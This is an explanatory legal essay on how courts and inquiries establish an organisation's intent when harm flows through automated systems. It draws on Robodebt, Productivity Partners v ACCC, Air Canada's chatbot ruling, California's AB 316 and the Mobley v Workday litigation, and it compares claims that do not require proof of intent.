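In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia applied this reasoning to the enrolment system of Captain Cook College, which offered online diplomas. The system did not involve AI. The federal government paid each student's fees as a loan, which the student had to repay with a 20 percent charge once they earned enough. Students incurred the debt if they were still enrolled on a "census date" two weeks after a unit began. The college recruited mainly through agents, who earned commission only when students stayed enrolled through that date.

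The college knew that some agents misled people or enrolled people who could not do the course, and it had two safeguards. Staff phoned applicants about two days after they applied, without the agent present, to check that they understood the debt. The college also withdrew students who did not take part online and could not be reached. Agents complained that enrolment was difficult, and the college's revenue fell. On 7 September 2015, the college dropped both safeguards. From then on, the agent was present when the applicant spoke to the college.

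| | Ten months before the change | About three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Fees claimed and kept | A$7.4 million | A$54.2 million |
| Students past the first census date who had never logged in | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Students past the first census date who completed no part of the course | 81.9% | 98.9% |

The college argued that it had never intended agents to misbehave or unsuitable students to enrol. The High Court dismissed its appeal and upheld the finding that its conduct was unconscionable, meaning so far outside acceptable commercial behaviour as to offend conscience. Justice Edelman explained that a person intends whatever they choose as an end or as a means to an end, even if they dislike it. Someone who flies to Manchester to escape pursuers intends to go there, even if it is the last place they want to be. The college's new system raised profits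 by enrolling unsuitable students, so the college intended those enrolments. The regulator did not have to show that any individual had made that choice.

Justice Gordon wrote that "Corporations 'think' and act through systems." She listed evidence that can establish what a system is for, including staff scripts, pay and promotion criteria, complaint procedures, audit results and "default settings on automated programs". The benefits office's threshold is one such setting.

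The ruling's reach is uncertain. Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* predicted that it would affect nearly every kind of corporate wrongdoing, including wrongdoing through AI. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, is more cautious. She says that, of the seven judges who heard the case, Gordon and Edelman endorsed reasoning consistent with her theory and two others arguably agreed with Gordon, but she accepts that the endorsement was "partial and constrained". The consumer law in the case also expressly covers a "system of conduct", which many laws do not.

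The college's managers also knew a great deal, so the case did not test the theory where it would be most needed. The college recorded more than 200 complaints about agents between 2014 and 2016. In late 2014, it learned that at a partner's online campus, which had no withdrawal process, about 85 percent of students past the census date had never logged in. Three weeks before the college dropped the safeguards, a manager urged the chief executive to keep them. A court could have inferred much of the college's intent from these records without a new theory.

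### How an average became a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It began as a pilot in 2015 and ended in 2020. Australian law bases these benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. The scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

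Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings for them. Under a simplified version of the rules, she gets A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

| Each fortnight on benefits | Using her real earnings | Using the average |
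|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

The apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights is A$5,850, although she was entitled to all the money she received. Averaging would have been accurate for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme compared the average with the earnings a person had reported to find fortnights in which the average was higher. It then invited the person to prove otherwise. If they did not, the government demanded repayment.

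Government staff had used averages before, but mainly as a reason to investigate. An officer would contact the person, ask employers for records, and rely on the average only as a last resort. Robodebt removed that investigation. Officials forecast about 867,000 reviews and savings of roughly A$1 billion.

In the 2015 pilot, 60 percent of people did not respond, and staff raised debts against them from the averaged figures. An official's draft briefing recorded this in July 2015, but his superior decided not to send it to the head of the department. The officials running the scheme therefore knew early on that not responding would often be enough to create a debt.

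Justice Bernard Murphy found in a 2021 class action judgment that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from them.

### The official explanations

Ministers first said nothing was wrong with the scheme, which they said protected the integrity of the welfare system. As complaints grew, they spoke of administrative errors that the government could fix. After the government agreed to repay people, the prime minister, Scott Morrison, said the problem had been dealt with. At the inquiry, ministers said their departments had not told them enough, and some senior officials said they had lacked the expertise to understand the scheme.

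The explanation given by Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, two officials who developed the scheme, deserves more weight. They believed that averaging the income of people who did not reply was no different in principle from using an average as a last resort. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme and the anti-corruption commission both accepted that they honestly believed this. They were still mistaken, because an unanswered letter is not evidence of steady earnings. In 2014, lawyers at the social services department had advised that calculating benefits from averages might be inconsistent with the law.

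An honest belief that the scheme was lawful does not explain why anyone thought its debts were accurate. A department could misread the legislation and still realise that dividing a part-year salary by 26 gives the wrong figure for each fortnight.

### Bant's reading of Robodebt

Bant begins with two facts that anyone running the scheme must have known. It calculated debts from averages, and it applied this method to people on benefits, whose incomes are often unstable. She concludes that the government, as an organisation, knew that false debts were inevitable. The method stayed the same throughout the scheme, so in her view the claim that it was a mistake became less credible over time.

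She then considers what surrounded the calculation:

- The government removed the officer who used to investigate, which left recipients to disprove the debt, in many cases with pay records from years earlier that nobody had told them to keep.
- It penalised people who failed to respond, including some who had moved house after leaving benefits.
- It took money directly from people's tax refunds.
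- It lifted a six-year limit on claiming these debts.
- It did not appeal when a tribunal ruled against a debt. The tribunal published only appeal decisions, so none of these rulings became public.

Bant argues that these features worked together to raise revenue, because the scheme could bring in substantial sums only if many people were unable or unwilling to dispute false debts. On this reading, the government was at least seriously reckless. She also thinks the scheme arguably had a predatory purpose, meaning it was designed to exploit people who could not defend themselves.

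The evidence is stronger for recklessness than for a predatory purpose. The list includes measures a government might adopt to collect debts it believes are real. Removing an officer also reduces staff costs, and an agency may decline to appeal because a case is too small to justify the cost. Bant reads these measures as one design, but an investigator would want to know when each one began and who proposed it. Her reading would be much more persuasive if the same team introduced several of them after the tribunal started ruling against the scheme.

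### Why the inquiries reached different verdicts

The inquiries into Robodebt seem to disagree, but they asked different questions.

| Who decided | Main question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Murphy (2021) | Could claimants prove that ministers and senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful? | There was little evidence that they did, though they should have known that averaging was unreliable |
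| Royal Commission (2023) | How did the scheme come about, and who was responsible? | It made findings of dishonesty and referred six people to the anti-corruption commission |
| National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) | Did any of the six engage in corrupt conduct? | Two did and four did not |
| Bant (2024) | What did the government know and intend as an organisation? | It knew that false debts were inevitable and was at least reckless |

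Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" when he approved the class action settlement. He wrote that it is one thing to show that officials should have known and "quite another thing" to prove that they actually knew. He added that, given a choice between a blunder and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the blunder. Because the case settled, no court tested the evidence at a full trial.

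The Royal Commission had far more documents and heard from the people involved. It found that the proposal the cabinet approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. It also raised the possibility that Morrison, then the social services minister, had "dishonestly refrained from making an obvious inquiry", which is close to an allegation of wilful blindness.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate the six referrals. The official who oversees it then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent former judge reopened the matter. Its report of March 2026 found that two retired officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

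- Mark Withnell, a manager at the department that ran the scheme, told social services officials in February 2015 that it would not use averaging, although he knew that it would. He then removed the references to averaging from the cabinet proposal.
- Serena Wilson, a senior official at the social services department, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog who investigated the scheme in 2017. In April that year, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law.

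The report did not find that Withnell meant to mislead the cabinet, because by then he may have come to believe that the scheme needed no new law. It attributed his conduct mainly to exhaustion and relentless pressure from his superior. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either official for prosecution, because the key admissions they made to it would be inadmissible in a criminal trial.

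The report cleared Morrison and three senior officials, Kathryn Campbell, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino. Morrison had received an earlier briefing that said averaging would require a change in the law. The final proposal said that no change was needed, and he testified that he had not seen the two documents as inconsistent. The proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission. The report accepted his evidence and concluded that he could not be expected to ask about a conflict he had not noticed. If he had asked, his department would probably have told him that it had resolved the issue.

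This reasoning shows the limits of wilful blindness in a large organisation. A minister who relies on a checklist may never suspect anything, and the officials who complete it may each believe that somebody else has settled the legal question. The report concluded that other departments, particularly the finance department, must have understood that the forecast savings depended on averaging. Many people therefore knew how the scheme worked, but the anti-corruption commission found only two individual acts of corruption. It agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of serious maladministration but pointed out that maladministration is not the same as corruption.

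Bant's conclusion is therefore compatible with all four findings that cleared individual officials, none of whom was on trial. Her account also does not depend on Withnell's deception. If he had told the truth and the cabinet had openly approved averaging, the scheme would have raised the same false debts against the same people.

### Whether the theory turns carelessness into intent

The program would have refused the same valid claimants whether the benefits director acted with intent, knowledge, recklessness or carelessness. An investigator who applied systems intentionality to the program alone would therefore reach the same conclusion in all four cases, and a careless office would look as guilty as one that intended the refusals.

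Bant can reply that the program is only part of the system. A careless office that had an appeals team and restored the old threshold after the first wave of complaints would have shown a different purpose from one that closed its appeals team. This is a good reply when a system has run for a long time. In the first few weeks, the office has no results to respond to, so there is much less evidence to apply the theory to.

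A second difficulty is that Bant infers knowledge from what is obvious about a system. This seems fair for Robodebt, because it is easy to see that dividing a year's income by 26 may not give what someone earned in a particular fortnight. But it comes close to treating what the government should have known as what it knew, and Murphy thought the claimants would struggle to prove actual knowledge. The inference would be even less fair for a program that learns from millions of cases. Before researchers tested the health program that Obermeyer studied, a hospital using it could see that it predicted costs, but not how badly it underestimated Black patients' needs. The theory should therefore attribute less knowledge to the deployer of a complex system at first, and more once the deployer has seen its results.

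Foreseeing a result is also different from intending it. Edelman wrote in the High Court of Australia case that even when someone believes a consequence is inevitable, that belief is only evidence that they chose it. Bant's argument that false debts were certain therefore establishes knowledge, but to establish intent she needs the further claim that the government was relying on those debts for revenue.

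An investigator could test that claim by estimating how much the scheme would have raised from real debts alone. Suppose staff properly checked a random sample and found that real debts accounted for A$800 million of the A$1 billion forecast. False debts would then look like a by-product. If real debts accounted for only A$200 million, the scheme would have needed the false ones to meet its target. That result would show what the scheme depended on but not whether anybody knew it, so the investigator should also check whether anybody had made a similar estimate before the launch. At the benefits office, no new estimate is needed, because the director's test run already showed that refusing invalid claims alone could not meet her savings target.

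The answer can also depend on how the investigator describes the system. "Recovering overpaid benefits" sounds like a lawful purpose carried out with some errors, while "charging people on the basis of averages unless they can disprove them" makes the errors look deliberate. Bant says a system has to be viewed at the right level of generality, but there is no formula for choosing that level. One safeguard is to describe what staff and software did in each case, and to leave out the purpose until the evidence supports one.

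One advantage of the theory over a search for guilty individuals is that an organisation gains nothing by keeping bad news from its executives, because the absence of audits counts against it. But a finding about the organisation does not identify who should lose their job, and when the organisation is a government, taxpayers pay any damages.

### English and American law

England would probably need legislation to adopt the whole theory. Its criminal courts still start with the individual who directs the company. Since 2023, a company has also been liable for economic crimes, such as fraud, that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. This extends liability to the acts of managers below the board, but still requires a guilty person. According to Bant, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on reform, concluded that her model was worth trying in legislation.

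Bant suggests that her theory would fit Britain's Post Office scandal. For about 20 years, the Post Office accused the people who ran its local branches of theft and fraud because its faulty accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing. Under the traditional approach, a prosecutor would have to establish which senior person knew that the figures were unreliable, and when. Bant would also count the Post Office's long and aggressive defence of Horizon, which continued as complaints mounted, as evidence of the organisation's own state of mind.

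American federal criminal law is broader in that a company can be guilty of a crime that any employee, however junior, commits within the scope of their job and at least partly to benefit the company. But some employee must usually have had the required state of mind, and courts have been wary of combining several people's states of mind to establish it. In 2010, a federal appeals court rejected using employees' collective knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly submitted false claims to the government.

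An American judge would therefore be unlikely to accept a system as a substitute for a person's intent, but could well admit it as circumstantial evidence of what managers intended. An investigator in the United States would collect the same settings, scripts and complaint records that Gordon listed, and would also need to find a manager who had seen them.

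## Choose a claim that does not depend on intent

An investigator may still have a strong case without finding a manager who saw the figures, because many legal claims depend on what a deployer promised, did or caused. Suppose a private insurer, rather than a government office, had sold the disability cover and lowered the threshold from 80 to 50. It would owe $4,000 to each of the 1,100 people it wrongly refused, whether its director had planned the refusals or copied the new threshold from a consultant's spreadsheet. The claimants would only have to show that their policies covered them.

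### What each claim requires

The rules vary between countries, so the table gives the usual position.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove about the deployer's mind | Excuse that can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Nothing | It never made that promise, or it kept it |
| Negligence | Nothing about what it actually thought, only that a reasonable organisation would have foreseen the harm and guarded against it | It took reasonable care, or nobody could have foreseen the harm |
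| Misleading conduct | Usually nothing | The statement was true, or ordinary customers would not have understood it that way |
| Discriminatory effect | Nothing | Something else caused the gap, or the practice meets a genuine business need |
| Product liability | Nothing | The product was not defective, or somebody else's later change made it so |
| Fraud | It knew a statement was false, or did not care whether it was true, and meant people to rely on it | It honestly believed the statement |

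A deployer can be liable for breach of contract even if it made an honest mistake, which would be a complete defence to fraud. The patients suing UnitedHealth can therefore win their contract claim by showing who made the decisions. Liability for misleading conduct also doesn't depend on intent. Trivago had to pay A$44.7 million although the judge never decided what its managers had been thinking.

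Courts in many countries are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, so a patient who fell after an insurer ended her nursing care too early would have a better negligence claim than someone who lost a $4,000 allowance. The investigator also has to check whether the law allows a given claim. Federal law displaced most of the original claims against UnitedHealth, and a government benefits office usually has no contract with its claimants, so they usually can't sue it for breach of contract.

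### What the claimant gives up

Lowering the threshold added 900 false denials, which would save the insurer $3.6 million. If all 900 people sued and won what they were owed, the insurer would gain nothing from those denials. If 5 percent did, it would pay 45 people a total of $180,000 and keep $3.42 million. The insurer would have to pay each of those 45 people $80,000, twenty times what it owed them, to cancel the gain.

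The law sometimes allows more than compensation, but then the deployer's state of mind matters again. California does not allow punitive damages for contract claims. For other claims, the claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud, which can include consciously disregarding people's rights. If the defendant is a company, the proof must normally implicate an officer, director or managing agent. Under the main federal employment statute, a job applicant who proves only a discriminatory effect can recover lost pay but not punitive damages.

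A class action is the other way to close the gap, because one case can cover people who would never have sued alone. For an insurer facing $4,000 claims, the court's decision on whether to allow a class may matter more than proof of intent.

As in the UnitedHealth case, a claim that does not depend on intent also limits the records a claimant can demand and may end without a finding about intent. The deployer can then pay and still call the refusals a mistake.

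### Air Canada's chatbot

In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could book at full price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline refused the reduction because its policy required him to apply before the flight. It argued that he should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812.02 in damages and fees, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025). The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had a duty to take reasonable care that what it told customers was accurate, and had not done so. Moffatt did not have to show that anyone at Air Canada knew what the chatbot was saying.

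Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) quotes the tribunal's reply that "in effect" this treated the chatbot as a separate entity, when it was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". In that passage, the tribunal is describing what the airline's argument implied. The case is nevertheless famous for the airline's supposed claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and a BBC article reproduced by the Senate committee attributes those words to the airline.

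Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts. There is also little in this one to show what the deployer intended, since a chatbot that contradicts the page it links to looks like an ordinary mistake. Moffatt still won, because this kind of claim does not require proof of intent.

### What California's AB 316 closes

California's legislature wrote the tribunal's conclusion into statute with AB 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The bill passed its final votes by 78 to 0 in the Assembly and 38 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

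The same section preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. These protections address an objection from the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which warned in June 2025 that courts might read the bill as excluding all such evidence. The version before the Senate committee that month did not expressly list what defendants could still argue.

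AB 316 therefore affects each of the common excuses differently.

| Excuse | Effect of AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The AI did it on its own | Closed |
| The system made an error | Closed if it means only that the AI acted alone; open if the deployer can show a cause that it could not have foreseen |
| The system is neutral | Open, because it denies that the system did anything wrong |
| The system only advises and a person decides | Open, as an argument that the AI did not cause the harm |
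| The vendor built it | Open, as an argument about the vendor's share of the fault |
| Nobody senior knew | Open where the claim requires knowledge, and mostly irrelevant elsewhere |

The excuse that the law rules out was probably the weakest. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used it successfully, and the Assembly committee called it a theoretical defence that did not appear to have been used in California. Claimants still have to prove every element of their case.

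The line between autonomy and foreseeability will probably be the most disputed. Suppose the insurer's program learns by itself to refuse people who have moved house twice. The insurer cannot argue that the program acted autonomously, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the pattern, which is nearly the same argument. According to an earlier analysis quoted by the Assembly committee, the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The final text protects evidence of foreseeability, so a court will have to decide how far the law still bars that argument.

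*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a law article about negligence and AI agents, argues that developers should not escape responsibility just because the exact path to a harm was novel or obscure. This seems right for thresholds, because a test run can show roughly how many valid claims a new threshold would refuse. The argument is harder to apply to a fault that no reasonable test would have found.

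AB 316 covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. A fixed list of codes such as Cigna's PxDx, or a formula such as Robodebt's division by 26, might fall outside that definition. But a deployer can hardly claim that a fixed list or formula acted on its own, so this gap matters less than it seems. AB 316 also doesn't stop a deployer from blaming its algorithm in a press release.

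The law firm Baker Botts points out that AB 316 applies to the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the business that uses it. A deployer cannot use the AI's autonomy as a defence even if it knew little about how the vendor's model worked. Baker Botts expects the remaining defences to depend on records of testing, monitoring and human oversight. If so, the law may help investigators by giving deployers a reason to keep documents that would show what they knew.

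No court seems to have published a ruling applying AB 316 in the law's first eleven months, perhaps because lawyers are leaving out an argument they know will fail. Connecticut has since adopted a similar rule. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, a state law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

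### Whether a vendor answers for its customers' decisions

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that he was rejected every time. One job's requirements matched the work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. The rejection for another job arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers that used its software.

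Workday replied that it only supplies software and that the discrimination laws do not cover it. Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). The federal statutes define an employer to include its agents. Workday could therefore be liable as an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had handed it their traditional job of rejecting applicants, even though software did the work.

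Lin tested Workday's position by supposing that a vendor deliberately sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and that the employers who buy it do not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew. Without liability for agents, it therefore appeared that nobody would be liable for the deliberate discrimination. Lin also limited who counts as an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its product takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

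The same order shows how much easier it is to sue over effects than over intent. Mobley's effects claim needed a significant disparity, a specific practice and a causal link between them. His hundred rejections, their timing and his allegations about biased training data were enough at that stage. His intent claim, which argued that Workday was aware of the discriminatory effects, failed because under the precedents that bind Lin, being "merely aware of the adverse consequences" of a policy is not intent to discriminate. She said he could ask to restore the claim if discovery produced evidence of intent.

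Other claimants can sensibly follow the same order, starting with a claim that needs no proof of purpose, using it to obtain records, and adding intent if the records support it. But the records can be hard to get. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs access to Workday's bias-testing data. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she held that legal privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. The plaintiffs therefore have to measure the disparity themselves.

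The case has grown since 2024. In her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim. She answered Workday's argument that it does not recommend candidates by pointing to the company's own description of a tool that rates the match between an applicant's skills and a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

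Three rulings in 2026 went mostly against the company:

- In March Lin held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring effects claims under federal age discrimination law, as HR Dive reported. Two appeals courts in other parts of the country have held the opposite.
- On 22 June she allowed claims under California's employment law to proceed. Maatman and colleagues' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* says that Workday is directly liable under that law for its own regulated conduct, so the claim does not depend on first proving that a customer broke the law.
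- On 6 July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. In November Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse wider classes. In the filings, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data produced in discovery did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

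Workday also makes a causal argument. The plaintiffs report rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features, and from nearly 500 that had not. This suggests that something other than the AI may have caused many of the rejections. But the two groups of employers could still have rejected applicants at very different rates. A better test would compare how applicants over and under 40 fared in each group. If the gap in outcomes was no wider where employers used the features, Workday's argument would be much stronger.

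AB 316 would not stop Workday from making any of these arguments, because they concern who decided and what caused the rejections. The employers can say that the software did the screening. Under Lin's approach, Workday and the employers gain less by blaming each other, because an employer remains responsible for hiring it delegates and its agent can be responsible too.

### Texas and the federal government

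By contrast, Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect on the same day as AB 316, emphasises intentional misconduct over impact, as Baker Botts notes. The act forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. A discriminatory effect is not enough on its own to prove that intent, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

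Suppose an employer learns that its screening tool rates women lower than equally qualified men, but keeps using it because replacing it would be expensive. The employer knows about the effect but does not want it, so it has a good defence under the Texas act. To overcome that defence, the attorney general would need evidence such as an email welcoming the result, or a refusal to switch to a fairer tool that cost no more. A woman the employer rejected could still bring an effects claim under federal employment law.

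There is a reasonable case for the Texas rule. Groups of applicants can differ in experience or qualifications, so a gap in results does not always mean that a tool is unfair. A company that fears liability for every gap may also adjust its scores to remove them. Effects claims address these concerns by letting the employer justify the practice. The Texas act does not require that justification, and the state must instead prove intent, which is the hardest thing to prove.

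The federal government has also retreated from effects claims. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that on 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using these claims. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Lin let the age claim go forward less than a month later. But private claimants are now less likely to get help from an agency that can demand records before anyone sues, so the difficulties over Workday's age data and bias tests matter more to them than before.

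### Product liability in Europe and America

European Union members have until 9 December 2026 to write a revised product liability directive into national law. It will apply to products that reach the market after that date, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the defendant refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely but technical reasons make it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

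The directive has two large gaps for someone investigating a deployer. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a patient harmed because her care ended early might have a claim, but someone who lost only an allowance or a job offer would not. It is also aimed mainly at manufacturers. A deployer that only uses a product is normally outside it, although one that substantially modifies the product can count as its manufacturer. Moving a threshold from 80 to 50 is a doubtful case, because the vendor built the program to allow it. The vendor could argue that its program was safe at 80 and that the deployer's choice caused the harm.

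In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law for such cases, the AI liability directive. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant was at fault, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Claims against deployers for careless use of AI therefore still depend mostly on each country's own law.

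American courts are still working out when software counts as a product. Matthew and Maria Raine are suing OpenAI in California over the death of their son. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they plead strict product liability for defective design and failure to warn, with negligence as an alternative. Product liability fits a claim like theirs, against an AI system's maker over a death, better than it fits a dispute about a refused payment.

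### The case for objective standards, and its critics

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) give the broadest argument for claims that do not depend on intent. Criminal law, copyright and free speech law often make liability depend on intention. Current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a person who acts through a program might escape liability they would have faced if they had acted through an employee. Ayres and Balkin would hold the people who design, deploy and use AI to objective standards. Some of these standards require a certain level of conduct, such as reasonable care, while others presume that people intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what they do.

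Their starting point differs from the problem of the blame-shifting deployer, because the insurer's director has intentions that a court can examine, even though the insurer's program has none. Objective standards are useful here for the practical reason that intentions are hard to prove and deployers hold most of the evidence.

The presumption of intent is riskier than the duty of care. It would probably have saved Mobley's intent claim, if he could show that Workday should have foreseen the effects of its tools. But it would also put the same label on a company that wanted to exclude older applicants and one that failed to check, so the public would learn much less from a finding of intent than it does now.

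In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) instead set out factors for deciding when a particular legal doctrine should treat an AI's conduct as intentional, without making the AI a legal person. They cite experiments in which autonomous AI agents persisted in goals and formed strategies. The approach may help with an agent that devises its own way to cut costs, but it adds little for a scoring program that only applies a threshold somebody gave it.

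Liability without fault also has a moral drawback. A profitable deployer may see damages as the price of refusing valid claims, and that price is low if few people sue. Higher damages or class actions could raise it, but they would still not make the deployer give the reasons that Rubel and colleagues think it owes. Carelon's settlement over its fax machines, for example, did not establish whether anyone had meant to block requests. A claimant who mainly wants the money may accept that, but a regulator deciding whether to trust the company again has more reason to insist on an answer.

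Businesses object that such liability punishes honest mistakes and discourages useful automation. TechNet said AB 316 risked imposing strict liability, and the trade group Chamber of Progress said it would discourage investment. These objections are weak against AB 316, because the law leaves the basis of liability unchanged. They are also weak against an ordinary contract claim, because an insurer that wrongly refuses a $4,000 claim by honest mistake already owed the $4,000.

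The objection is stronger against extra liability that applies only to machines. Suppose an office's caseworkers wrongly refuse 400 valid claims a year and a program would wrongly refuse 200. If the law charged the office an extra $10,000 for each of the program's mistakes and nothing for a careful caseworker's, using the program would add $2 million a year in liability. The office might then keep using caseworkers, even though their mistakes harm twice as many people. Ayres and Balkin's principle is that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a person with a program. One remedy would be to apply the principle in reverse too, so that nobody owes a higher duty for that reason either. If the office owed the same amount for a wrong refusal by a caseworker or a program, it would have no legal reason to prefer the less accurate method.
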